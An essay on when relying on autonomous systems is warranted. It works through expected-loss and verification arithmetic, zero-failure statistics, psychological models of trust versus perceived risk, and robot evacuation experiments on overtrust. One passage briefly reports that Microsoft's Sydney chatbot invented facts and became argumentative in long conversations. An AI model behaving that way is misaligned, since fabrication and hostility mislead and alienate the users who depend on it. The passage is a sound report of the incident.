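# Trustworthiness and risk in autonomous systems: how risk assessment should inform reliance on machines

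## Trust, risk and the decision to rely on a machine

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars and programs that write and run software. People who use these systems hand over work that the machine may get wrong, and its mistakes sometimes harm other people. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and regulators have all tried to work out when this is reasonable. They keep asking whether a machine has to meet a fixed standard or only do better than whatever it replaces, and whether an acceptable level of risk is enough to make a machine trustworthy.

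Deciding whether to leave a robot vacuum cleaner running while you are out illustrates most of the vocabulary of risk and reliance. Leaving it running is *reliance*, which means letting a system do something whose failure would harm you or others. The machine might jam under the sofa, knock over a lamp or, if it navigates by camera, leak pictures of the home. The *risk* consists of these possible harms, each with a probability and a *severity*, or how bad it would be. A jam is likely but trivial, while a leak is unlikely but could be serious. The owner can move the lamp and disconnect the camera from the internet. The risk that remains after these safeguards is the *residual risk*, and if she decides she can live with it, it is an *acceptable risk*. Someone always has to make that decision, whether it is the owner, a company or an aviation authority.

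*Trust* is a user's willingness to leave a system running although it could do harm. *Trustworthiness* is whatever in the system and the people who run it makes relying on it warranted, whether or not anyone trusts it. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, point out that either can exist without the other, using a robot vacuum as their example. Its users mostly care whether it cleans, returns to its dock and keeps their data private. Certifiers also want a security analysis and a record of who has had access to the data. An owner will therefore trust a vacuum that cleans well but leaks footage, even though it doesn't deserve that trust. If a sound vacuum stops halfway to recharge without explanation, its owner may think it is broken and stop using it. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic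 Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, associate over-trust with harm and under-trust with lost benefits and extra work, since people who doubt a machine either abandon it or monitor it closely.

Trustworthiness also depends on the job. MITRE, an American non-profit research corporation, defines it in *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) as a system's real competence, given the authority people grant it and the possible consequences of its actions. A vacuum that is trustworthy on a living-room carpet may not be trustworthy on a hospital ward. A system's *operating conditions* are the places, tasks and circumstances for which someone has judged it fit, including the people around it. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, requires a system to dependably do its job well, avoid doing undesirable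 things, and be used correctly by the people who work with it. Testing the machine alone cannot establish that last condition. Tate's example is AI for reading medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, it raised costs without raising detection rates, and some patient outcomes were worse.

*Appropriate reliance* means relying on a system when, and only when, its actual performance and the stakes justify it. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. By that definition, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system is merely complying, however good the results. This seems too strict for cases where nobody can tell good output from bad with reasonable effort. In those cases, a blanket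 policy of relying on the system may be right, depending on a calculation that weighs its performance against the stakes.

### The reliance rule

Suppose a firm can let a program prepare a legal filing that a clerk now prepares. The program saves an amount $G$ on each filing. A botched filing costs $L$, whoever botches it. The program fails with probability $p$ and the clerk with probability $q$. On average the clerk's errors cost $qL$ per filing, and the program costs $pL$ minus the saving. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, should use the program when $pL - G < qL$, or

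$$p < q + \frac{G}{L}$$

Suppose the clerk fails 2% of the time and using the program saves £50 per filing. If a botched filing costs £10,000, the program may fail up to 2.5% of the time. If it costs £1,000,000, the limit drops to 2.005%. The loss can easily vary this much between uses. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) observes that a wrong output may cause little loss in a routine information task and far more in a medical, financial or legal decision. Higher stakes leave the program almost no room to be less reliable than the clerk, but they do not by themselves require perfection, because the limit never falls below the clerk's own 2%.

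An older rule leaves that term out. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a yearbook essay from 1981–82, treated placing trust as a bet, worth making if the odds that the other person is trustworthy exceed the potential loss divided by the potential gain. His main example is a merchant banker who committed £200,000 on the strength of a phone call from a Norwegian shipowner. Under Coleman's rule, someone with £50 to gain and £10,000 to lose can tolerate a failure probability of about 0.5%. If the potential loss rises to £1,000,000, the tolerable probability falls to about 0.005%. Raising the stakes does push the tolerable failure rate towards zero here, because the banker could have refused the bet and kept the money. Much of the argument about whether machines must be nearly perfect depends on whether there is a safe way to decline, or whether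 declining means going back to a clerk, driver or doctor who also fails.

$G$ can be negative. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) derives a threshold of the same form for choosing between an AI agent and a chat assistant. If the agent takes more of the user's time, its reliability must exceed the assistant's by the extra cost divided by the cost of a failure. If the filing program cost £50 more than the clerk, it would need a failure rate below 1.5% at the £10,000 stake. At £1,000,000, a rate below 1.995% would be enough, because a small gain in reliability can justify the extra cost when failure is expensive.

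Some tasks have more than one failure rate. An alarm, for example, can miss a real fault or go off when there is none. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives an expected-value criterion for choosing between a human and a machine in such tasks. The criterion uses the probabilities of misses and false alarms for each, the loss from each kind of mistake, and the probability that a fault is present.

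### When a check is worth its cost

The firm can also have someone review the program's work. A review is worthwhile when it costs less than $p \times L \times d$, where $d$ is the chance that it catches an error. Suppose a program fails 4% of the time, too often to use alone at the £10,000 stake, and a colleague's review costs £40 and catches 80% of errors. The review prevents an average loss of 0.04 × £10,000 × 0.8 = £320, well above its cost, and only 0.8% of filings now go out wrong. It also reduces the saving from using the program from £50 to £10, which lowers the limit on the failure rate to 2.1%. Since 0.8% is below that limit, the firm should use the program, but only with the review.

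That sum assumes a caught error costs nothing to fix. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead models a worker who has to redo the task, so the benefit of catching an error is the loss avoided minus the cost of redoing the work. Deeper checking also costs more, as reviewers move from spotting obvious slips to recomputing results or consulting experts. An extra layer of checking is worthwhile only if its added benefit exceeds its added cost. Suppose a specialist's review costs £150 and catches 95% of errors. It costs £110 more than the colleague's and prevents only another £60 of loss at the £10,000 stake, but another £6,000 at £1,000,000.

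*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) formalizes this layer-by-layer comparison for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. It discounts the benefit of a check by the chance that the next agent spoils the work anyway. A check in this model catches only inherited errors, so even perfect checking can't prevent failures in the last step. Long chains also need more checks because errors accumulate. If ten independent steps are each right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. If each step is right 70% of the time, all ten are right less than 3% of the time. When per-step reliability falls below about 70%, the scheduling model in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) has the user confirm nearly every step.

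### What a clean record shows

All of this assumes that $p$ is known. Coleman thought that the probability that a trustee will keep faith was often the least well known of his three quantities, and the same is true for most new machines. The main evidence is often a run of trials in which nothing went wrong.

If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure. This is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

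The upper bound on a failure rate is often surprisingly high even when no failures have been observed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent for radiology that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate, twelve times the old agent's rate. Getting the bound down to the old rate would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

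For the filing program, 120 clean filings would bring the bound down to the 2.5% limit at the lower stake, and about 150 would bring it down to the 2.005% limit at the higher one. Raising the stake therefore hardly changes the number of filings needed in this case, but a more reliable alternative to the program would greatly increase it. If the clerk failed once in 10,000 filings, the limit at the £1,000,000 stake would be 0.015%, and the firm would need 20,000 clean filings. A limit of one failure in a billion hours, similar to targets used in aviation, would need three billion hours without a failure. Higher stakes also increase the loss from misjudging $p$. If the program's true failure rate is 3%, using it in place of the original clerk loses £50 a filing at the lower stake and £9,950 at the higher one, which is a reason to pay for better evidence.

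Winkler and colleagues argue that a decision should use the average of the plausible values of $p$, weighted by how likely each one is, rather than the upper bound, which is not an estimate. If doctors expected beforehand that the new agent would be about as risky as the old, the 167 clean cases bring that average down to 0.022%. They should switch if they use that figure, but not if they use the 1.8% bound. Using the upper bound can also understate a danger. One of the three researchers had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after some 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the upper bound for the rate of false alarms, and 5.3% when calculated with the average.

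This is right for someone making their own decision with honest prior beliefs, but the average depends heavily on those beliefs. Someone who starts by treating every possible reaction rate as equally likely would get an average of about 0.6% from the same 167 patients, four times the old agent's rate. An authority judging a manufacturer's product has good reason to prefer a bound that does not depend on the manufacturer's optimism.

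The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that with 299 clean trials, the chance of wrongly passing a system with a 1% harm rate is below 5%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, likewise plans for a few hundred runs in each setting to support a claim of less than 1% damage. Samples of this size are nearly useless for assessing rarer harms. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the harm rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence.

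These counts also require the trials to be independent and to resemble real use, which tends to differ from trials. Microsoft's chatbot codenamed Sydney invented facts and became argumentative in long conversations, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), and Microsoft responded by capping their length. This in effect limited the chatbot to conditions in which its failure rate was tolerable. An average failure rate can also hide differences between tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who adopt a system on its average reliability because they cannot see the error risk of the task in front of them. If a program fails on 0.5% of the filings that make up nine-tenths of its work and on 10% of the rest, its average failure rate is 1.45%, well within the 2.5% limit, but its failure rate on the remaining tenth is four times that limit.

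### Where expected loss is a poor guide

Failures can be correlated. A pool of clerks with a 2% error rate will get about 20 of every 1,000 filings wrong, scattered across clients. Copies of one program could have the same average error rate if they worked perfectly for 49 days and got every filing wrong on the fiftieth. The reliance rule treats these cases the same, although a firm might survive the scattered errors but not a day when every filing is wrong.

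Correlation also undermines checking. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers who decide by majority vote, with a verifier to check them. In one of its harsher settings, a shared failure affects 10% of cases, and each worker errs in 90% of those cases and 20% of ordinary ones. The majority is then wrong in about 12% of all cases, and roughly 85% of those errors come during shared failures. If the verifier errs in 2% of ordinary cases but is always wrong in a shared failure, it catches only about 15% of the majority's errors. Using $d = 98\%$ in the checking rule, based on ordinary cases alone, would therefore greatly overstate how many errors the verifier catches.

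Comparing average outcomes makes sense when many ordinary outcomes can later make up for a bad one, which is impossible after ruin or death. Suppose a person whose entire wealth is £1,000,000 saves £50 each time she relies on a machine, but would lose everything if it failed. If a safe alternative is available, the rule lets her rely on the machine at a failure rate just under one in 20,000. If she does so 10,000 times over a working life, her chance of ruin is about 39%. Few people would accept that risk, though a large insurer facing the same odds on each of thousands of clients might. Coleman limited his own rule to people with no aversion to risk. For losses that nobody can recover from, it seems more sensible to cap the total probability of loss over the whole period of use than to compare averages, even if the cap means giving up some expected gain.

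The formula also assumes that whoever gains from using the machine bears all the losses. Tate includes makers, passengers and insurers among those with a stake in a self-driving car, but also everyone else on the road, who may gain nothing from it. He notes that a regulator protecting the public might tolerate less risk of injury than a manufacturer would. Suppose a botched filing does £1,000,000 of damage but the firm is liable for only £10,000 of it. If the firm counts only its own losses, it can accept a failure rate of up to 2.5%, but the limit falls to 2.005% once everyone's losses are counted. Compared with using the clerk, a machine that fails 2.5% of the time leaves the firm no worse off and loses other people an average of £4,950 more per filing.

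## Models in which trust is weighed against perceived risk

The reliance rule gives the failure rate below which a firm should hand work to a machine. Few people calculate this rate before following a satnav or switching on an autopilot. Psychologists' best-known account of how people actually decide is that someone relies on another party when their trust in it exceeds the risk they perceive. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) developed this idea for managers, employees and colleagues, and automation researchers later adapted it to machines.

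### Trust between colleagues

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. This distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. An employee may know that her boss always punishes people who bring bad news, which makes her less willing to be vulnerable to him. She may also cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her.

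How much a person trusts someone else depends partly on her own *propensity* to trust, a stable trait that matters most before she knows anything about the other person. After that, it depends on how she sees three of the other person's qualities. *Ability* means skill in a particular domain, so she might trust an analyst with a spreadsheet but not with an important customer. *Benevolence* means wanting to do her good, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* means sticking to principles that she finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs would lack integrity in her eyes unless she approved of that principle.

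A weakness in ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust. Suppose an employee wants to tell a mentor about a mistake she has made. An able and honest mentor with no attachment to her might use the information to benefit the company at her expense. A kind but inept one might tell the wrong person and damage her career. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in the relationship, because she can learn about it from others, and benevolence to matter more as she gets to know the mentor.

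A supervisor deciding whether to let an employee handle a major account compares her trust in the employee with the risk she perceives. Mayer and colleagues limit perceived risk to the chances of gain and loss that arise outside her relationship with this employee, such as those that come from the size of the account. If her trust is greater than the perceived risk, she hands the account over, and otherwise she keeps it. Trust is only the willingness to hand it over, so she is not exposed to harm until she does. If the employee does well, she will think better of his ability, benevolence or integrity the next time she has to decide.

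Some risks involve no trust. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain, but he doesn't trust the weather, because there is no other party to make himself vulnerable to. This makes the model awkward to apply to machines, because Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for parties who seem to act of their own will, and a satnav arguably has more in common with the weather than with an employee.

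### From colleagues to machines

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) still uses this definition. Because machines have no intentions, Lee and See replace ability, integrity and benevolence as the bases of trust with performance, process and purpose: how well the machine works, whether its methods suit the situation, and whether its designers meant it for this use.

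These models distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an act, because other factors also affect whether a person relies on a machine. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still work by hand because she has no time to engage it. Researchers who equated trust with use would wrongly conclude that she distrusts it. Perceived risk affects her intention to use the controller, as do her workload, her confidence in her own skill and the effort of engaging it.

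*Calibration* is Lee and See's term for how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is *overtrust*, and trust that falls short of them is *distrust*. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its automated navigation system and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, out of distrust, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be too coarse, as when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, or when someone judges a whole system by one component. In experiments, however, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

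The evidence that trust affects reliance is fairly strong. In work by Lee and Moray that Lee and See review, an equation describing how trust changes over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The effect of a person's propensity to trust is less obvious, because people who readily trust automation are not necessarily careless. In another experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

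Poor calibration can also perpetuate itself. An operator who distrusts a pump controller will run the pump by hand and won't see how the controller now performs. Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust does not fully recover when a machine becomes more reliable. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can end up with very different levels, because only one of them uses the machine and sees how it performs.

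### Right about the machine, wrong about the alternative

Calibration compares a person's trust only with what the machine can do. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) also considers what she expects to happen without the machine. It argues that the two definitions of trust describe successive steps in one decision. She first forms an attitude towards the machine, which is trust as Lee and See define it. The paper calls this *perceived trustworthiness*, meaning what she expects to happen if she uses the machine. She then weighs it against *perceived risk*, which in this model means what she expects to happen if she does not. The result is her willingness to rely on the machine, which is what Mayer and colleagues call trust.

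Their example is a commuter who takes the interstate to work at rush hour and wants to arrive on time. One morning, she has left plenty of time, and an outdated navigation system suggests local roads. The system uses only current traffic data, so those roads may fill up before she reaches them. If she stays on the interstate, she will probably arrive slightly early. If she follows the system, she could be early or late, with early slightly more likely. Another morning, a crash has blocked every lane, and an advanced system that forecasts traffic tells her to take the next exit. She will almost certainly be late if she stays and early if she leaves.

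She should ignore the outdated system, which Wisniewski and colleagues call *appropriate distrust*, and follow the advanced one, which they call *appropriate trust*. Following the outdated system would be *inappropriate trust*, and ignoring the advanced one would be *inappropriate distrust*. She might ignore the advanced system if she had recently got through the traffic quickly and a navigation system had once misled her.

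Now suppose she knows exactly how unreliable the outdated system is. Her trust is calibrated, but she will still follow the system if she has little faith in her own sense of the traffic and expects to be late on the interstate. The firm with the filing program could make the same kind of mistake. At the £10,000 stake the program's limit is 2.5%, but a manager who thinks the clerk fails 5% of the time, when the true rate is 2%, will accept a program that fails up to 5.5% of the time. She would then wrongly use a program that she knows fails 3% of the time, because she has overestimated how often the clerk fails.

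People misjudge the alternative to relying on a machine, particularly when the alternative is doing the work themselves. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that performed exactly as well as they did. In another experiment, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. Publishing a machine's failure rate will not correct this misjudgment unless people also learn how often they fail without the machine.

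According to Wisniewski and colleagues, the other way to go wrong is through one's attitude to risk. Suppose the interstate gets the commuter to work 5 minutes early on 95% of days and 40 minutes late on the rest, while local roads get her there 10 minutes early on 55% of days and 10 minutes late on the rest. On average, she arrives 2.75 minutes early by the interstate and 1 minute early by local roads. Even so, if she cares only about avoiding the worst outcome, she will follow the navigation system onto the local roads.

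This is less clearly a mistake. If she would lose the job by arriving 40 minutes late, taking the local roads is sensible. Wisniewski and colleagues call her trust inappropriate because they compare the most likely outcome of each choice, which is a poor test for dangerous machines. The most likely outcome of a ride in almost any driverless car is a safe arrival, even if the car kills people a hundred times as often as a human driver would. Wisniewski and colleagues prefer to compare the full range of outcomes where the data allow it, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give a rare disaster.

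Their model also reverses the effect of risk. For Mayer and colleagues, higher perceived risk is a reason for the supervisor to keep the account. In the Sandia model, perceived risk is the risk of the alternative, so the crash on the interstate raises it and strengthens the case for following the navigation system. Wisniewski and colleagues say Mayer and colleagues meant this too, since the 1995 definition excludes the other party. But the 1995 article also refers to the perceived risk "of the trusting behavior", which is the risk of handing over the account. The Sandia version is the better guide to a decision because it includes the risk of the alternative. Survey answers about how risky a situation feels could support either model, depending on which risk people had in mind.

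### Whether trust and risk share a scale

Trust can be compared with perceived risk only if both are measured on the same scale, and Mayer and colleagues do not provide one. They suggest measuring willingness to be vulnerable with one survey and perceived risk with separate questions. A trust score of five out of seven and a risk score of four out of seven do not show that trust is greater, any more than 20 degrees is greater than 15 kilograms. The comparison can therefore explain any decision after the fact. If the supervisor handed over the account, her trust must have been higher than the risk. It is still possible to test whether people delegate more as trust rises at a given level of risk, and less as risk rises at a given level of trust.

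Benefits cause a similar problem. Devitt (2018) points out in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that people agree to unreasonable privacy policies from online services they do not trust, because the services are too useful to resist. Mayer and colleagues count possible gains as part of perceived risk, so they could reply that the prospect of a gain lowers it. This preserves the rule, but "risk" then covers most of what matters in the decision apart from trust.

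The Sandia model does have a common scale, because both sides of the comparison are forecasts, in this case of how early or late the commuter will be. However, Wisniewski and colleagues doubt that people actually form such forecasts, and advise researchers not to try to measure them in full. The model is therefore more convincing as an account of what people should do than of how they think.

A common scale also turns trust into a prediction, which many philosophers would reject. *Risk and Trust* (2012) divides philosophical views of trust into three families, which treat it as rational risk-taking, as something non-calculative or as a moral attitude. Only the first makes trust easy to compare with risk. Treating trust as a prediction loses little when the machine is a satnav. But a company that profits from its machine might hide the machine's faults, so a regulator has to judge the company's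 integrity before accepting its accident figures. Devitt suggests that trust in an autonomous system could rest on the machine's reliable operation and the integrity of the organisation that built it.

### Counting risk twice

In *Analysing the Relationship Between Risk and Trust*, Josang and Lo Presti (2004) observed that few models of trust dealt explicitly with risk, and Wisniewski and colleagues made a similar criticism twenty years later. In *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) try to address this by distinguishing two kinds of perceived risk. *Situational risk* comes from the circumstances, such as driving in heavy rain. *Relational risk* comes from depending on a particular machine, such as a car that tends to miss lane markings.

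From the limited research available, Stuck and colleagues conclude that situational risk affects whether people rely on automation, while relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. The second finding is unsurprising, because someone who thinks a car is likely to fail already has a low opinion of its ability. Relational risk may therefore be little more than distrust. Situational risk is closer to what Mayer and colleagues weigh against trust.

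The comparison goes wrong if situational risk also lowers trust. Suppose that, on a common scale, a passenger's trust in a driverless car is 0.8 and the perceived risk of the trip is 0.6. If something raises the risk to 0.75, she still takes the ride, but if it also lowers her trust to 0.7, she refuses. Her refusal may be sound if the cause is heavy rain, because rain can make a crash more likely whoever is driving and can also impair the car's cameras. If the cause is that she now has a baby with her, a crash would be worse but the car drives as it did before, so trusting it less would count the same fact twice.

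Some experiments suggest that trust and perceived risk affect each other. In *No Risk No Trust* (2019), people reported the most trust in an automated driving system, and the least relational risk, when the introduction described it as highly reliable and the driving situation was low-risk. The traffic seems to have influenced their opinion of the system. They may have counted the same risk twice, or they may have reasonably expected the automation to cope less well with difficult traffic. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) found that people who received high-risk information about automated driving trusted it less than a control group did, while those who received low-risk information trusted it more. Mayer and colleagues would predict this if people took the information as evidence of the vehicle's ability. A cleaner test would make failure more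 harmful without making it more likely, and ask people how capable they thought the machine was.

### How severity raises the bar

Devitt argues that the level of trust people need depends on the impact of the decision. She suggests that, on a scale from 0 to 1, someone might need to trust a surgeon at 0.99 before agreeing to brain surgery, but a checkout clerk at only 0.65. Elderly people who keep PARO, a robot seal, for company lose very little if it malfunctions, but people could die if a rescue robot does. The same software could end up in both low-risk and high-risk machines. A harvesting robot that drops one vegetable in ten may be good enough, but dropping one child in ten during a rescue at sea would be "absolutely unacceptable".

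The figures are illustrations, and they omit what would happen without the surgeon or the robot. A patient who will certainly die without an operation has reason to accept a surgeon who succeeds much less than 99% of the time. If human rescuers dropped one child in five, a robot that dropped one in ten would save more children. Devitt's verdict on the rescue robot is right if someone else would drop fewer than one in ten, as she presumably assumes.

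Devitt treats severity as raising the standard a system must meet, while others, including MITRE, build it into trustworthiness itself. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which Schlicker and colleagues proposed in 2025, does something similar. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), the model holds that a system's actual trustworthiness results from how well its characteristics match an individual's standards for it. The same robot, working the same way, could therefore be trustworthy to a farmer and untrustworthy to a lifeboat crew.

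Both approaches can give the same answer, but it helps to separate the severity that comes from a machine's design from the severity that comes from how it is used. Engineers can make a machine's failures less harmful, for example by padding a robot's arm so that a collision bruises someone instead of breaking a bone. This makes the robot itself more trustworthy, even if it collides just as often. If the robot is moved from working with vegetables to working with children, the robot is unchanged but has to meet a higher standard. An organisation that mixes the two can count severity twice, by marking a system down because hospitals are dangerous places to use it and then demanding a higher mark for use in hospitals.

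Devitt also hypothesizes that trust rises with a machine's competence until it reaches human level and then falls, because people can no longer follow what the machine is doing. She says this needs testing. Her example is the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 was very strong but made no sense to him at the time. If an AI platoon commander gave an equally baffling order that seemed to put lives at unnecessary risk, she writes, soldiers ought not to trust it, even if it proved more competent than human officers. Her argument about soldiers is stronger than the hypothesis because it does not depend on failure rates. Soldiers have a duty to disobey obviously unlawful orders, and they cannot do so if they have learned to obey orders that look wrong.

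### Trust as one minus the probability of an accident

Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, merges trust and risk into a single number for humanoid robots that work alongside people. Trust here belongs to the robot, as a measure of its confidence that it can keep operating safely. If $P$ is the estimated probability of an accident, trust is

$$T = 1 - P$$

The robot estimates $P$ from warning signs such as a slipping foot or a weakening grip. If it has detected $m$ different kinds of sign, and $q$ signs in all, within a short period, then

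$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-cq}}{1 + e^{-a(m-b)}}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The top of the fraction grows as signs accumulate, and the bottom makes $P$ rise steeply once several kinds of sign occur together. In a simulated fall onto a person, the robot's foot slips, its torso twists, and its centre of mass then shifts sideways, all in just over a second. The estimated probability of an accident rises from 0.12 to 0.46 to 0.81, so trust falls from 0.88 to 0.54 to 0.19. When trust drops below 0.3, the robot halts its next step, extends its arms and braces itself. In the simulation, this prevented the fall.

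The method could give robots earlier warning than a safety system that reacts only when they hit something. In the 126 incidents that Wen collected from papers, industry reports and online videos, about 73% of accidents involved at least two overlapping warning signs. But all the incidents led to some kind of accident or hazard, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a foot slips harmlessly. The figure of 0.12 is therefore not a measured accident rate, and Wen calls the formula heuristic. The formula also gives $P = 0$ when the robot has detected no warning signs, which means complete trust in a robot whose sensors may have missed something.

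The formula does not include severity. Wen's twelve types of accident include startling someone, dropping a tool and falling on a person, and a 12% chance of any one of them gives the same trust value, 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.3, the emergency measures start only when the estimated chance of an accident exceeds 70%, so a 46% chance of falling on a co-worker would not trigger them. Wen also intends the robot's movements to become gradually more cautious as trust falls.

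The cut-off should instead depend on what an accident would cost. Suppose an emergency stop costs £5 in lost work and always prevents the accident. If dropping a tool costs £10, the robot should stop when the chance of dropping it exceeds 50%, that is, when trust falls below 0.5. If falling onto a worker costs £50,000, it should stop when the chance of a fall exceeds 0.01%, that is, when trust falls below 0.9999. By Wen's own estimates, the robot should have stopped under this second threshold when its foot first slipped.

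## The evacuation robot and other experiments on trust under risk

According to the trust models, someone who has just watched a robot get lost on the way to a meeting room should hesitate to follow it out of a burning building. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this with a fake fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, and almost everyone followed the robot.

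### Following a robot through smoke

The 42 volunteers, mostly college students, did not know that the study involved an emergency. Each followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side and steered by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. In the main experiment, the robot took 13 people straight to the room. It led another 13 into the wrong room first and drove in circles before reaching the right one.

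Each volunteer then filled in a survey and read an article behind a closed door. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was outside, glowing red and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in by, which had exit signs, was in a different direction.

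All 26 people followed the robot, although the researchers had expected the 13 who had seen it get lost to refuse. That group was too small to rule out some reluctance. If one person in five would refuse, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 followed.

They then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot, using 16 more volunteers. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. According to Wagner's slides in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, the robot gave six people incorrect guidance during the emergency itself, pointing them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Some still followed its directions.

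In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, so 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups did too. A later account by three of the researchers, *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), implies that only two people left, since it reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had not seen it fail.

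### Why they followed

When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their trust from what they had just done. Most participants had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, but few had noticed the exit sign, because they were concentrating on the robot. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger.

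At first, the researchers thought that the robot might have become an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency. Wagner said that people seem to believe such robots know more about the world than they do. By 2018, he and his colleagues were less sure that trust was involved. People in emergencies often become passive and accept instructions, and these participants may not have realised that they had a choice. In the researchers' theory, a person trusts a robot only if she recognises an alternative to relying on it. People can still rely too much on a robot without trusting it in this sense, but if they do so because they have not seen the exit sign, the remedy is to make the sign more visible rather than to lower their opinion of robots.

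### Whether following was a mistake

Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. If they thought it was staged, they would have seen no risk in following the robot. They had agreed to follow a robot for a study and could correctly assume that a university would not put them in real danger. Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. But since nearly everyone followed it, the comparison could hardly have shown a difference.

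A field experiment by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner and colleagues describe, avoids this problem because the participants did not know they were in an experiment. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it posed as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. The experiment shows that people defer to robots even when they aren't trying to be helpful participants in a study. It does not show that they would ignore a danger they took seriously, because those 13 people may have thought a bomb very unlikely.

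Following the guide robot might have been sensible even if the fire had been real. The robot had got lost on the way to a meeting room, which is evidence of poor navigation, but a building's emergency guide might know where the fire is, and the smoke was in the hallway the volunteer had come through. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her way in has become dangerous and, having seen the robot go round in circles, a 20% chance that it is pointing the wrong way. If both mistakes would be equally bad, she should follow the robot.

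People do not always choose well without a guide, either. Evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through. In his slides, Wagner links crowding at these exits to high casualties, citing the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. Wagner (2021) notes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that some people were still at their desks six hours after the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center began. A robot that sometimes points the wrong way could still save lives overall if it gets people moving.

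This defence does not apply to the people who headed for the dark room, because they could see that furniture was in the way. It is also weaker for those who had heard that the robot was broken, although they might have assumed that someone had fixed it. The clearest evidence of overtrust therefore comes from some members of a group of six.

### The same choice on a screen

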